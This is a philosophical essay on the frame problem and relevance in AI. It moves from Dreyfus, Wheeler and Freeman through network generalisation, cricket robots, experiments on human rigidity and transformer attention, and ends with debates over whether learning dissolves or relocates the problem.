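Dreyfus recognised that the frame problem "reasserts itself when we need to change contexts". His answer comes from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Other situations that have been relevant before remain at the edge of a person's experience and can attract attention, much as someone looking at the front of a house feels drawn to walk round and see the back. This may explain how people switch between situations they know. It explains the goldenrod example less well, because a handicapper may never have seen pollen decide a race. A handicapper who still recognised that the goldenrod mattered would probably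 be combining general knowledge about allergies with what they knew of this horse. That looks like inference, which Dreyfus wanted to treat as secondary. He wrote in 2007 that the ability no longer seemed a mystery, but he did not work through the example.

### Freeman's rabbits

Wheeler first made a different objection in 2005. Dreyfus said that the problem does not arise for beings who are always already in a meaningful situation, but he had not explained how any physical mechanism could be such a being. Wheeler argued that cognitive scientists have no good reason to give up a troubled theory until a rival can provide that explanation.

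Some researchers had already tried to do without detailed internal models. Rodney Brooks's robots at MIT consulted their sensors continually instead of updating a description of the world. Pengi, a program by Phil Agre and David Chapman, played a video game by responding to objects according to their role in the action, such as a block of ice close enough to kick. Dreyfus considered both an advance but was not satisfied, because Brooks's robots responded only to fixed features and Pengi did not learn, and in both cases the designers had decided beforehand what could be relevant.

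In reply to Wheeler, Dreyfus turned to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had spent years recording brain activity in alert, moving rabbits. Roughly, Freeman's account of smell is that a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food, and success strengthens the connections between neurons that were active together. When the rabbit is next hungry and meets a similar smell, the whole olfactory bulb (the part of the brain that first receives signals from the nose) becomes active, and its activity then settles into a pattern, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it starts. Each such pattern is an attractor, and the states that lead to it form its basin of attraction. The whole landscape of basins stores the rabbit's past experience.

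Freeman found that these patterns matched what a smell meant to the rabbit rather than the stimulus. When a rabbit learned a new smell, the patterns for all the other smells shifted. Dreyfus concluded that the rabbit has no store of separate items to search for the relevant one. A carrot's smell selects a pattern that readies the rabbit to eat, so the brain doesn't have to represent the carrot neutrally and then work out that it matters. The landscape collapses and re-forms with every sniff, which keeps the rabbit from getting stuck in one way of perceiving the situation. If an action goes worse than expected, the brain jumps to another attractor.

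This at least outlines a mechanism, which Freeman had modelled on a computer. But Freeman did not claim to know in detail how stronger connections produce an attractor. Dreyfus adds in a note that the model needs a form of reinforcement learning to guide the rabbit's movements towards the carrot, so it partly relies on a method engineers use to train artificial agents. Wheeler agrees that something like Freeman's dynamics may underlie the background, but denies that this requires giving up representations altogether.

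Dreyfus also leaves it unclear how the rabbit could tell that a smell was unlike any it knew. If its brain activity always settles into some existing pattern, an unfamiliar smell may settle into one that formed for a familiar smell, much as a network may label a frog as a cat or a dog. The rabbit would then discover the mistake only after acting, when things went badly. That delay may be acceptable when the mistake is eating a bad carrot, but not when an aircraft is about to land.

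Dreyfus did not think Freeman's model would soon lead to intelligent machines. What is significant for people depends on their needs, body size, ways of moving and culture. A program would therefore need a model of the brain and a detailed model of the human body and its motivations, and he thought there was no chance of achieving this.

### What counts as similar

Dreyfus welcomed neural networks when they became popular again in the 1980s. They could learn to map situations to responses without anyone giving them a theory of the subject, so he had an answer to critics who had asked what expertise could be if not rules. But he and his brother Stuart suspected that the problem of common sense would return in a new form.

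A useful network has to generalise, giving new inputs the same output as training inputs of the same type. Dreyfus and Dreyfus ask what makes two inputs the same type. They compare this to the "continue this sequence" questions in intelligence tests, which have more than one possible answer. After 2, 4, 8, most people would say 16, because each number is double the last, but 14 also fits if the steps are 2, 4 and 6. People mostly agree because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. As in Goodman's "grue" problem, a network's training examples fit more than one definition of the type, so when it gives an unexpected answer, one could equally say that it has failed to generalise or that it has been using a different definition all along.

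Designers can restrict a network to a family of generalisations they consider sensible, and enough examples may then rule out all but one. The Dreyfus brothers object that the designers have then supplied the common sense for that one context, and the network will have none for others. They conclude that a network may need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain to share our sense of an appropriate generalisation. They add that, to learn human-like associations from its own experience, it must also have needs, desires and emotions like ours, and a humanlike body that can be injured.

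Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) also argue, in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, that a network has so many adjustable weights that even tens of thousands of training cases do not determine them all. Two networks can therefore agree on every training case and differ completely on new inputs, depending on details such as their initial weights. This is correct, and it supports the claim that a network must share people's sense of similarity to generalise as they do, but not the claim that it needs a humanlike body. Such a body is one possible source of that sense, but a network might also acquire enough of it from a very large number of human judgements, which their argument does not rule out.

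They illustrate the danger with what they call a legend. The US Army wanted an early neural network to recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees. Researchers photographed a wood without tanks and then with tanks, and trained a network to tell the two sets apart. It also did well on photographs the researchers had kept out of the training. To make sure, the researchers took more pictures in the same wood, and this time the network failed completely. Eventually someone noticed that the pictures without tanks came from a cloudy day and the pictures with tanks from a sunny one. The network had learned to tell a wood with shadows from a wood without them. The photographs kept back for testing could not have exposed this, because they came from the same two days, so every sunny picture had tanks and every cloudy one had none.

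The story is probably untrue. Hubert Dreyfus repeated it almost word for word in his own book of the same year but left out the word "legend", as Jeff Kaufman noted in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many later versions, none of which leads back to a report of the experiment. They disagree about the decade, whose tanks were used, and whether the tanks were photographed in sun or cloud.

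In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. An early study from the project describes a step that removes absolute brightness from the images, which would have made the mistake in the legend harder to make.

The most likely origin of the tank story is a comment from the audience at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk, about fifty years earlier, on a network that detected tanks in a picture. By his account, he stood up afterwards and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He did not say that anyone checked. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that people who retold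 his remark gradually turned it into a finding. This fits the evidence, but nobody can now confirm it.

Milder versions of the fault are well documented. The same essay cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, who trained image classifiers (not neural networks) on one collection of photographs and tested them on another. A car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% to 36%, because it had learned features of the collection as well as features of cars.

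## Acting within a context and noticing that it has changed

Wheeler argues that the frame problem divides into two problems. The within-context problem is to explain how a purely mechanical system can act appropriately, flexibly and fluidly within a context. The between-context problem is to explain how it can do so in a world where the number of possible contexts is indeterminate and the need to adapt to new ones never ends. Similarly, a car classifier may be very good on one collection of photographs but fail on a new one.

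Solving the within-context problem for many contexts does not solve the between-context problem. Suppose a robot makes tea faultlessly. Its designers could add parts for cleaning cupboards and answering the door, but it would still handle only the contexts they had prepared it for, and might well go on making tea if the kitchen caught fire.

### A cricket that recognises by not responding

Wheeler takes his answer to the within-context problem from a robot cricket. A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards the male's song and ignoring other sounds. One might expect her brain to identify the song, work out where it is coming from and then decide to approach. The robot that Webb (2001), in *View From the Boundary*, describes gets by with much less. Its two ears combine their signals after a fixed delay, which makes the response depend on the direction of the sound and work best near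 the pitch of a male's song. The rest is a network of four artificial neurons that send pulses:

1. On each side, an input neuron adds up the sound from its ear and fires when the total passes a threshold.
2. Each input neuron excites an output neuron, which controls turning, and blocks the signal from the input neuron on the other side. Whichever side fires first therefore determines the turn.
3. Each further pulse from an input neuron has less effect on the output neuron, unless a gap gives the connection time to recover. A sound without the right pattern of gaps has too little effect to steer the robot.

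The robot reliably tracks only songs whose syllables repeat at a rate within the band that real crickets prefer. It has no component for identifying the song. In a 1993 passage that Wheeler quotes, Webb wrote that such a mechanism provides recognition "through the failure of the system with any other signal".

Webb also draws a lesson for biologists who look for recognition inside the brain. Some neurons in real crickets fire faster the more attractive the song is, and so do the robot's output neurons. But the firing rate has no function in the robot, which responds long before there have been enough pulses to estimate a rate.

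In Dreyfus's regress, a program starts with neutral data and needs rules to give them relevance. The cricket's mechanism needs no such rules because it drives the legs only when there is a song to follow. Wheeler thinks the same can be true of a machine that uses representations. He describes a robot, built by Franceschini and colleagues in 1992, that heads for a light while avoiding obstacles. As it moves, it makes a temporary map of the directions to avoid, measured from its own position, and uses the map to choose its next movement. It never calculates an obstacle's shape or absolute position, so it has no store of neutral facts to sort through. This example is a good reply to Dreyfus's claim that any use of representations brings the frame problem with it, but only for a context that evolution or a designer has already chosen.

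The cricket robot, though, responds to a song with the wrong rhythm as it does to silence, by tracking nothing. It avoids a mistake without detecting that the song is unfamiliar. This also works only where doing nothing is safe. A cricket loses little by staying put, but an aircraft on its approach cannot stop and wait.

An ordinary classifier lacks even this protection. It always returns the label that scores highest, so the network trained on cats and dogs will label a frog as one or the other. Engineers can make it withhold an answer when its confidence is low, but this helps only if its confidence is low on inputs it wasn't trained to handle.

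The cricket's design would help with the frog but probably not with the closed runway. The circuit responds whenever the right cue is present, whatever else is going on. A runway with a cross on it still has its edges and corners, so a mechanism tuned to those would respond as usual. Crickets have the same weakness, since they will walk towards a loudspeaker playing cricket song.

Real crickets are less rigid than the robot. Bent and Hedwig (2021), in *Tolerant pattern recognition*, held female crickets in place on a ball that turned under their feet, and measured how strongly they steered towards different sounds. Chirps of normal pitch and length but without the usual pulses had very little effect on their own. When these odd chirps alternated with normal ones, the females steered 59% as strongly as they did towards a fully normal song, compared with only 28% when silence replaced the odd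 chirps. A normal chirp apparently makes a female accept distorted chirps for a while, which would be useful outdoors, where echoes blur the song.

It can also mislead her. *Sequential Filtering Processes Shape Feature Detection in Crickets* reports an experiment where an attractive song came from directly overhead, so it gave the females no direction to walk in, while an unattractive sound came from the side. The females steered towards the unattractive sound. Recognising the song seems to switch on steering, which then follows sounds the cricket would otherwise ignore. This simple kind of context changes what counts as relevant, but the cricket has no check on whether the new sound belongs to it.

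### Two explanations of how agents change context

Wheeler accepts that special-purpose mechanisms like the cricket's do not explain how an agent adapts to new contexts. To explain this, he proposes what the philosopher Andy Clark calls continuous reciprocal causation, in which each component of a system partly determines, and partly depends on, what many others are doing. The components' roles can change radically over time, so the system has no fixed division of labour that suits only one context.

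Wheeler's main example is the GasNet, a small artificial network whose neurons communicate through both connections and a simulated gas. The neurons' activity affects the release of the gas, which spreads through the network and changes how the neurons it reaches respond. Researchers used simulated evolution to produce GasNets that control robots. Many of the successful ones had only a few neurons and connections but behaved in complex ways over time, and he argues that such networks can reorganise themselves on a large scale.

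Wheeler admits that the evidence is "far from decisive". The robots did simple homing and discrimination tasks, which are a long way from an open-ended range of contexts. Also, a system that can reorganise may still do so inappropriately. The parts of a storm shape one another continuously too, but the storm does not adapt to anything. Wheeler says that selection or learning must tune the system, but they can tune it only on situations that have already occurred. This does not explain why the result should suit a context unlike any of those, which was the original between-context problem.

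Dreyfus thought that brains work roughly like this, but he wanted the same process to solve both problems, and he gave representations no basic role in it. In his account, the background familiarity that people build up through skilful coping also lets them change contexts. Experience changes how situations look to them, as a city looks different to someone who knows their way around it. If a situation doesn't clearly call for one response, or if the response goes badly, the person learns to make finer distinctions.

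This suggests that one sign of a new context is that no response seems clearly right. But in an unfamiliar situation, the wrong response can also seem clearly right. The closed runway looks like a good place to land to anyone who overlooks the cross. Dreyfus says that when something apparently irrelevant turns out to matter, familiarity with the world allows people to "step back and figure out what is relevant and how". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he does not explain how they figure it out, and without that explanation he has only restated the problem.

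### Breakdown

Something also has to prompt an agent to stop acting as usual, and in Heidegger's account this is a breakdown. A driver hardly thinks about a tyre until a puncture makes it conspicuous, and then she starts to deal with it. Equipment can also attract attention by being missing when someone needs it, or by getting in the way.

The driver is still in a context at this point, because she sees a damaged tyre that is keeping her from getting to work rather than a lump of rubber with a certain mass. Heidegger thought that the more urgently someone needs what is missing, the more the remaining equipment looks like a mere object. Wheeler and Dreyfus agree that people use representations to solve practical problems like this, even if they did not need any while things were going smoothly.

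An agent can find out through breakdown that something has gone wrong, but, as with Freeman's rabbit, this may happen only after it has acted. Some mistakes never disrupt the action. Someone cleaning an old painting with the wrong solvent may be pleased by how easily the dirt comes off, and only later learn that the solvent also removed the varnish and some of the paint.

To do better than this, an agent has to notice the change before its action fails. Discussions of noticing often run together three different abilities:

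- **Registering a change.** The new feature makes some difference to the agent's internal state.
- **Judging that the change matters.** The agent connects the feature with what it is trying to do.
- **Judging that its own skill no longer applies.** The agent concludes that its usual way of acting, or of deciding what matters, is unreliable here.

An agent can have any of these three abilities without the others. A landing network's representation might differ slightly when there is a cross on the runway, while the outline it traces stays the same. The network would then have registered the cross without treating it as relevant. A pilot who knows that the cross means "closed" judges that it matters and breaks off the approach, but she has no reason to doubt her skill, because her training covered closed runways. A pilot who has never seen such a cross can't tell whether it matters, but she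 may break off the approach too if she realises that she can't tell. This self-doubt may be the most useful of the three abilities in a really new situation, since it doesn't require knowing what the new feature means.

### How well people notice

Dreyfus's claims about skilled people rest largely on descriptions of everyday experience. Psychologists have tested how people behave when a practised method stops being the right one, and found that they do worse than his claims suggest.

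In the classic experiment, which Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people measure out a target amount of water by filling and pouring between three jars of different sizes, A, B and C. The problems below come from a list in *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness and rigid thinking. Problems like the first one train people to use the long method, B − A − 2C.

| Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Target | Long method gives | Short method |
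| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | 9 (wrong) | A − C |

After five practice problems solved by a long method, most of Luchins's subjects kept using that method when a short one would do, whereas nearly everyone without the practice used the short one. In one comparison, under ordinary conditions, 58% of the subjects failed a problem that only the short method could solve. When experimenters told 98 schoolchildren that the test was timed and would affect their grades, only 3 solved the problem.

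Luchins believed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference, but he gave no systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this on 81 students, who each did 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. They then attempted two problems that either method could solve, one that needed the short method, and two more that either could solve. Among students with no practice, 95% solved the problem that needed the short method. All of those who did 10 practice problems solved it, but only 75% of those who did 20 and 43% of those who did 40. The groups had only about 14 students each, so the percentages are rough, but the overall decline was statistically significant.

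Someone who uses the long method has not necessarily failed to notice something. When both methods work, the long one takes a little more time but still gives the right answer. Binz and Schulz (2021) reanalysed Luchins's data and explain the habit as a sensible use of limited time, since looking for a better method also takes effort.

The problem that needs the short method is more revealing because it produces a small breakdown. Anyone who does the sum in the last row of the table gets 9 instead of 6, yet more than half of the students with the most practice failed the problem. Their scores don't show whether they overlooked the discrepancy or saw it and couldn't think of another method. The breakdown seems to have helped many others. Across all the groups, 29% of students used the short method on both of the earlier problems where either method would work, and 54% used it on both of the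 later ones. That fits Heidegger's account, although solving the problem in between had also taught people the short method.

In *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) looked for the same effect in strong chess players rather than in students who had just learned a trick. They used positions that had a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution often kept players from finding the better one, and it lowered experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. But stronger players were less affected, so expertise seems to protect people from the effect more than it causes it.

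In a related study, the same three researchers recorded players' eye movements. The position contained a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Experts found the longer solution and said they were looking for a shorter one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. Other experts found the three-move checkmate when the researchers had removed the familiar one by changing the position, so the first group had the skill to find it. The first group sincerely but wrongly believed they were looking for alternatives, which makes an agent's report that it has looked for alternatives rather weak evidence that it has.

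Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) tested whether experts would notice something that did not belong in the scene. They asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, which are small, roughly round spots that can be a sign of cancer. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

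A gorilla has no bearing on the number of nodules in a lung, so in a sense the radiologists were right to ignore it. But they apparently never became aware of it, rather than seeing it and deciding that it was irrelevant. Dennett wanted an agent that ignores most things and still responds when one of them turns out to matter. The radiologists did the ignoring very well, but the same habit of attention could hide an unexpected finding that mattered to the patient.

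These results support McDermott's point that people overlook things too. We also can't be sure that a pilot would wonder about the cross on the runway, since one busy with a strong crosswind might not see it. But the experimenters chose these situations because they expected people to fail in them, so we can't infer much from the failure rates about how often people miss important changes in ordinary work.

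People can also recover from such failures with little help. When Luchins had subjects write "Don't be blind" on their papers, over half used the short method on the remaining problems. The radiologists could easily identify the gorilla once the researchers pointed it out. An image classifier with fixed labels can't use a hint like this, and its engineers would normally have to retrain it on new examples.

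## Whether learning removed the problem or moved it

A programmer has to specify what is relevant in a rule-based program, but a neural network learns this in training. Some people conclude that the frame problem does not arise for trained networks. Others conclude that training moves the problem to situations where what the network learned about relevance no longer applies.

### The argument that the problem has gone

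The dissolution claim rests on a diagnosis of where the problem came from:

1. The frame problem comes from storing facts as sentences and having to select the relevant ones by explicit rules.
2. A trained network does no such selecting.
3. So the frame problem does not arise for a trained network.

In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) attributes roughly this view to people who build AI systems. He writes that they often dismiss Dreyfus because they have replaced rules with networks that learn from data. Shakeri thinks they are wrong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their diagnosis some support. It restricts its example of a tea-making robot to designs that store explicit, sentence-like facts in order to show the problem clearly. It also traces much of the problem's philosophical importance to the assumption that computation over representations explains thought.

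The argument works for the logical frame problem, because a network without axioms needs no frame axioms. Whether it works for the relevance problem depends on how that problem is defined. If the problem is how a set of sentences can capture relevance, it trivially doesn't arise for a system without sentences. But if the problem is how an agent picks out what matters without examining everything that doesn't, a network faces it too. Training might have solved this second problem, perhaps very well, but that would not mean networks never had it.

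### How a transformer weighs relevance

The best case for learned relevance is the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its central operation is called attention. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it as a way of combining information from all the words in a text, with weights that reflect their relevance in context. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words:

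1. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
2. It multiplies each vector by three matrices of learned weights to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at that token, the key encodes what kind a token can supply, and the value carries the information itself.
3. To score one token's relevance to another, it multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, entry by entry, and adds up the results. It then divides by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key.
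4. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.
5. The token's new vector is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

If the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V.

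Take Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", where "it" refers to the class. Suppose that keys have four entries, so √d_k = 2, and that the query for "it" is (2, 2, 0, 0). The first entry stands for being a noun and the second for being a thing rather than a person. (These numbers are invented, and entries in real networks seldom have such tidy meanings.) For three of the earlier words, the calculation might go like this:

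| Word | Key | Score | e to the score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| student | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 / 2 = 2 | 7.4 | 0.117 |
| chose | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 0 / 2 = 0 | 1.0 | 0.016 |
| class | (2, 2, 0, 1) | 8 / 2 = 4 | 54.6 | 0.867 |

The new vector for "it" therefore consists mostly of information about the class. If the sentence had continued with "because she" instead, the query might have been (2, −2, 0, 0). With the same keys, the scores would be 2, 0 and 0, and "student" would get 79% of the weight.

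A transformer runs many of these attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and repeats the operation over many layers. Later layers compute their queries and keys from vectors that earlier layers have adjusted to the context.

Transformers offer a good answer to Dreyfus's regress of rules for choosing rules. A transformer does the same multiplications on every input, and its attention weights differ because the inputs do. A word and its context can help interpret each other over several layers, and the calculation ends after a fixed number of layers. Shakeri agrees that deep learning avoids the problem Dreyfus found with rules.

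Attention also helps answer the objection that a search needs a search term. A transformer's query works like a search term, but the network computes it from the context, so nobody has to supply it.

A transformer does not meet Dennett's demand that an agent should really ignore most things. Each attention head scores every earlier token, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 scores per head, and softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. R2D1 ran out of time doing something similar, but a transformer can finish because each score is a small calculation and a chip can do a great many at once.

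However, the matrices normally stay fixed after training, so the network computes the weights for each new text by a standard that comes from the training data. The weights are also only relative, as Shakeri points out. Subtracting 10 from every score in the table leaves the weights unchanged, although every match is now poor. A head can in effect indicate that nothing is relevant by putting its weight on a token whose value is close to zero, but it has to learn when to do so during training.

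### An older dispute about networks

Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about this long before transformers, in debates over connectionism, the project of modelling the mind with neural networks. In *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) take the frame problem to be that of modelling people's ability to see the relevant consequences of events. They consider a solution that uses intrinsic representations, which share the structure of what they represent. A scale model is a simple example. Pulling a toy wagon also moves the toy bomb on it, so nobody has to write an axiom stating that the bomb moves with the wagon.

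Haselager and Van Rappard concluded that the frame problem was as serious for neural networks as for classical programs. Networks had looked promising because their representations are distributed, with each piece of information spread over many numbers. Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that such representations could hold and process large amounts of information with a complex structure, or that the models that seemed to do so would work on a realistic scale.

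The doubt about scale was reasonable in 1998, but later results have weakened it. Millière and Buckner report that models trained only on text with subjects and verbs side by side can still make verbs agree with subjects many words away. In another experiment, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal vectors, and its agreement got worse, so the model had been using that information. These networks clearly represent and use grammatical structure, though grammar is only one kind of structure.

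Richard Samuels makes an objection that does not depend on scale. In *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance* (2010), he describes the problem as how people determine which of their representations are relevant to a task. He defends classical, rule-based computation, and thinks many versions of the problem exaggerate either what people can do or what a classical theory has to claim. But some versions remain hard research questions for any satisfactory theory of cognition, including one based on networks.

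It seems right to treat the relevance problem as a test for every kind of system, so moving from rules to networks doesn't by itself settle whether a system passes. Billing (2011), in *Achilles' heel of cognitive science*, similarly concluded that the frame problem applies to some extent to many connectionist models. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 13 language models on a task based on the problem.

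The premise that trained networks do not select among stored sentences has a further weakness. Samuels (2018) notes in *Classical Computational Models* that some networks may implement a classical process, in which case they could inherit its difficulties. Many language-model agents also literally store sentences. Suppose an agent keeps several hundred notes on a software project, and someone asks it to rename a file. It then has to work out which notes are out of date. If it corrects the obvious one and leaves the rest alone, it is following the sleeping dog strategy, and it may overlook a note as the tea-making robot overlooked the spoon.

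### What training can leave out

The argument for the relocation claim starts from what a network keeps of its input:

1. Training keeps the differences between inputs that helped in training, and may drop others from the network's representation.
2. A difference that training dropped can later matter.
3. A warning computed only from what the network kept is the same with or without the dropped difference.
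4. So the agent cannot notice from within that the difference now matters.

The first step follows from how training works, since training adjusts a network only to reduce error or increase reward. Shakeri gives an example of how much the measure of error can remove. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by giving the average of the right answers for each input. Suppose half the pilots in the training data pass a tower 10 degrees to the left and the other half pass it 10 degrees to the right. The average is 0 degrees, straight at the tower. Other measures of error keep the two groups apart, as he acknowledges, but somebody has to choose one of them.

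The step about warnings has a short proof. Let r(x) be the network's representation of an input x, and let w be any warning computed from r(x) alone.

If r(x) = r(x′), then w receives the same numbers for x and x′.
Therefore w(r(x)) = w(r(x′)).

It makes no difference how complex w is, as long as it depends only on the representation. It could be a confidence score, a second network or a long chain of reasoning.

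A hypothetical landing network reads two numbers from each image: the runway's sideways position p, from −1 on the far left to 1 on the far right, and the amount of white paint between the runway's edges, m, from 0 to 1. It outputs r = ap + bm as the position, and training sets the weights a and b. The four training images show a runway on the far left and one on the far right, each once with no paint and once with a lot. The correct positions are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 fits all four, so r = p and the paint doesn't affect the output.

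Now the aircraft approaches a runway at p = 0.2. If the runway is open and has little paint, m might be 0.1. If the ground crew has painted a large cross on it, m might be 0.9. In both cases r = 0.2, so an alarm that sounds when r is below −1 or above 1 stays silent. Any other alarm based on r alone would also treat the two runways alike.

The result changes if no training image contained paint. Then m = 0 in every image, and any value of b fits the data. Ordinary training adjusts b in proportion to the error multiplied by m, so b keeps its starting value. If that was 0.3, the cross moves r from 0.2 to 0.47, which places the runway too far to the right. A network may therefore retain less information about a feature that varied in training without affecting the correct answer than about one that never appeared.

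Large networks also rarely give two different images exactly the same representation. If the representations are only close, an alarm that responds smoothly will give almost the same reading for both, but one that amplifies small differences might tell them apart. How much information real networks lose therefore has to be measured.

Parts of this argument have well-known defenders. Fodor held that anything a person believes could turn out to be relevant, and in Dreyfus's goldenrod example, something normally irrelevant decides a race. Shakeri defends a general version of the first step, that any architecture that brings out some patterns obscures others. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, reaches a conclusion close to the last step by a different argument, that an algorithm cannot switch frames because "there is only one frame". The proof is elementary, and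 the argument about noticing is a reconstruction from these pieces.

### How far the argument reaches

Broad training weakens the first premise. Developers train language models on up to trillions of words, and almost any difference helps to predict some piece of text. A model trained on aviation manuals will predict them better if its representation distinguishes a cross from other markings. Such a model probably discards far fewer differences than a network that only learned to trace runways. But a network can keep a difference without using it. Millière and Buckner warn that researchers may be able to decode information from a model's internal numbers even if its predictions do not depend on that information. The proof would not apply to a landing system that represented the cross without using it, but the aircraft might still descend.

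Broad training also means that fewer contexts are new to a model, so a difference it has dropped should matter less often. This is probably the main reason language models cope with so many situations their developers never planned for. They need to generalise from the combinations of circumstances they have encountered, because they could not encounter them all. Forty yes-or-no features already have about 1.1 trillion combinations.

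Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical view that language models mostly interpolate: they handle cases sufficiently similar to their training examples and become unreliable beyond them. The similarity has to be of an appropriate kind, which brings back the Dreyfus brothers' question about what makes two inputs the same type. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested giving a learner better access to the relevant aspects of a subject, so that it learns more from experience. That may work well, but it requires the teacher to know what is relevant. Rare situations also occur regularly when a system makes many decisions, since one that makes a million a day will meet a one-in-a-million situation about once a day.

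The premise about warnings assumes that the warning depends only on what the network kept. Engineers can avoid this dependence by connecting a separate monitor to the raw image. In the example, a monitor that reads m directly could tell the two runways apart. It would still need a way to determine whether the difference matters, because heavily painted runways were common in training and were safe. A monitor that reacted to everything new would be useless, since no two skies have exactly the same clouds. So the monitor needs its own criterion for relevance, and it may have its own blind spots. It can still help without another monitor to check it. If each system misses 10% of dangerous changes and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. The benefit shrinks if both were trained on the same data, because they are then likely to miss the same things.

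A final, serious objection to the conclusion is that an agent can reason, look again and ask. The proof concerns a single input, but an approaching aircraft produces thousands of images, and the crew can also read notices about closed runways or call the tower. A language-model agent with access to those notices could learn of the closure even if its camera network had dropped the cross altogether. Looking again or asking brings in new information, but reasoning alone may not help, since it can start from the same incomplete representation, as it perhaps did for the chess experts who believed they were looking for another solution.

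An agent that checks its situation only when something seems wrong still depends on the warning that failed. It can also check routinely, like a pilot who always checks whether the runway is open and so does not need to notice a problem first. Routine checks take time and cover only what someone thought to include, but they protect against many dangers that the agent could not have noticed on its own.

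The claim that learning moved the problem is therefore strongest for a narrow network that gets one kind of input and cannot ask for more. For a broadly trained agent, "cannot notice from within" is too strong. The proof also applies to people, who cannot tell two situations apart if both have exactly the same effect on their brains. People and machines differ in how much information they keep and how readily they look again.

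### Whether relevance requires something at stake

Some critics think that the difference between organisms and machines is more fundamental than this. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that algorithms cannot solve the relevance problem because they "never even encounter it". This sounds like the dissolution claim, but Jaeger and colleagues mean it as a criticism. Their reasoning is roughly this:

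1. What is relevant to an agent depends on its goals and on how the situation helps or hinders them.
2. Living things have goals of their own, because they have to keep making and maintaining themselves or die.
3. An algorithm has only the goals that people give it, and it works in a "small world" where every problem is already well-defined.
4. So only living things have to work out what is relevant to them.

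Jaeger and colleagues call the ability to turn ill-defined problems into well-defined ones relevance realisation. On their account, even a bacterium has it. An organism balances competing strategies, and may switch between opposite ones, depending on how well it is progressing towards its goals. They argue that no algorithm can fully capture this process, because an organism's goals, its actions and the opportunities around it keep changing one another.

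Relevance does depend on goals, but the goals don't have to be the agent's own. Engineers gave the landing system its goal, and the cross is relevant to that goal whoever chose it. The point about small worlds is also less convincing for a machine with a camera. Its inputs are well-defined in a formal sense, because every image is a grid of numbers, but that format doesn't determine which numbers matter when a runway is closed. Someone could similarly describe everything the eye sends to the brain as a pattern of nerve signals without solving any of the brain's problems.

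Having something at stake isn't enough to make an agent notice what matters. A female cricket will walk towards a loudspeaker playing male cricket song, even though she needs a real male to reproduce. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that stakes are still necessary, because an animal that suffers from its mistakes has a reason to keep checking. That may be so, but training also gives a network's mistakes consequences, since it changes the network to make them rarer. It is hard to settle by definition alone whether this has the same effect as suffering does in an animal.

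In an earlier paper, Jaeger describes language models as programmed for the single task of finding correlations in data to complete phrases, and infers that they can have no goals of their own. Millière and Buckner call a related inference the "redescription fallacy", which is to treat the objective that shaped a model as a complete description of what the model does. They add that developers usually train language models further for other purposes. Their objection doesn't show that models have goals of their own, but it does mean that we can't work out what a model is able to do from its training objective alone.

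Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, also start from theories that tie the mind to a living body, but they separate agency from ability. They argue that a language model is not an autonomous agent because it is not the product of its own activity, does not generate its own norms or goals, and is only partly the source of its interactions. Yet they accept that such models now pass several common-sense tests designed to be hard for machines, and they describe a language model as "a library-that-talks" that can take part in purposeful tasks. On this view, a system can find what matters to someone else's goal without having a goal of its own. That seems more plausible than denying that the system faces the frame problem at all. The critique still applies to the goal itself, because if training gave a system the wrong goal, the system may have no other standard for judging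 that goal.

Shakeri makes this last point in Heidegger's terms. He argues that in people, anxiety can be a sign that a whole approach is wrong. A manager who schedules staff by algorithm may feel that something is badly wrong even though she is optimising correctly. An AI system has no such feeling because it lacks what Heidegger called care, meaning that nothing matters to it, so it cannot step back and ask whether it should be optimising at all. For Shakeri, replacing rules with vectors only "relocates" the trouble "from logic to geometry". His point is broader than the relocation claim, because the trouble he has in mind is the habit of treating everything as material for calculation. He thinks a better warning system would only continue that habit.

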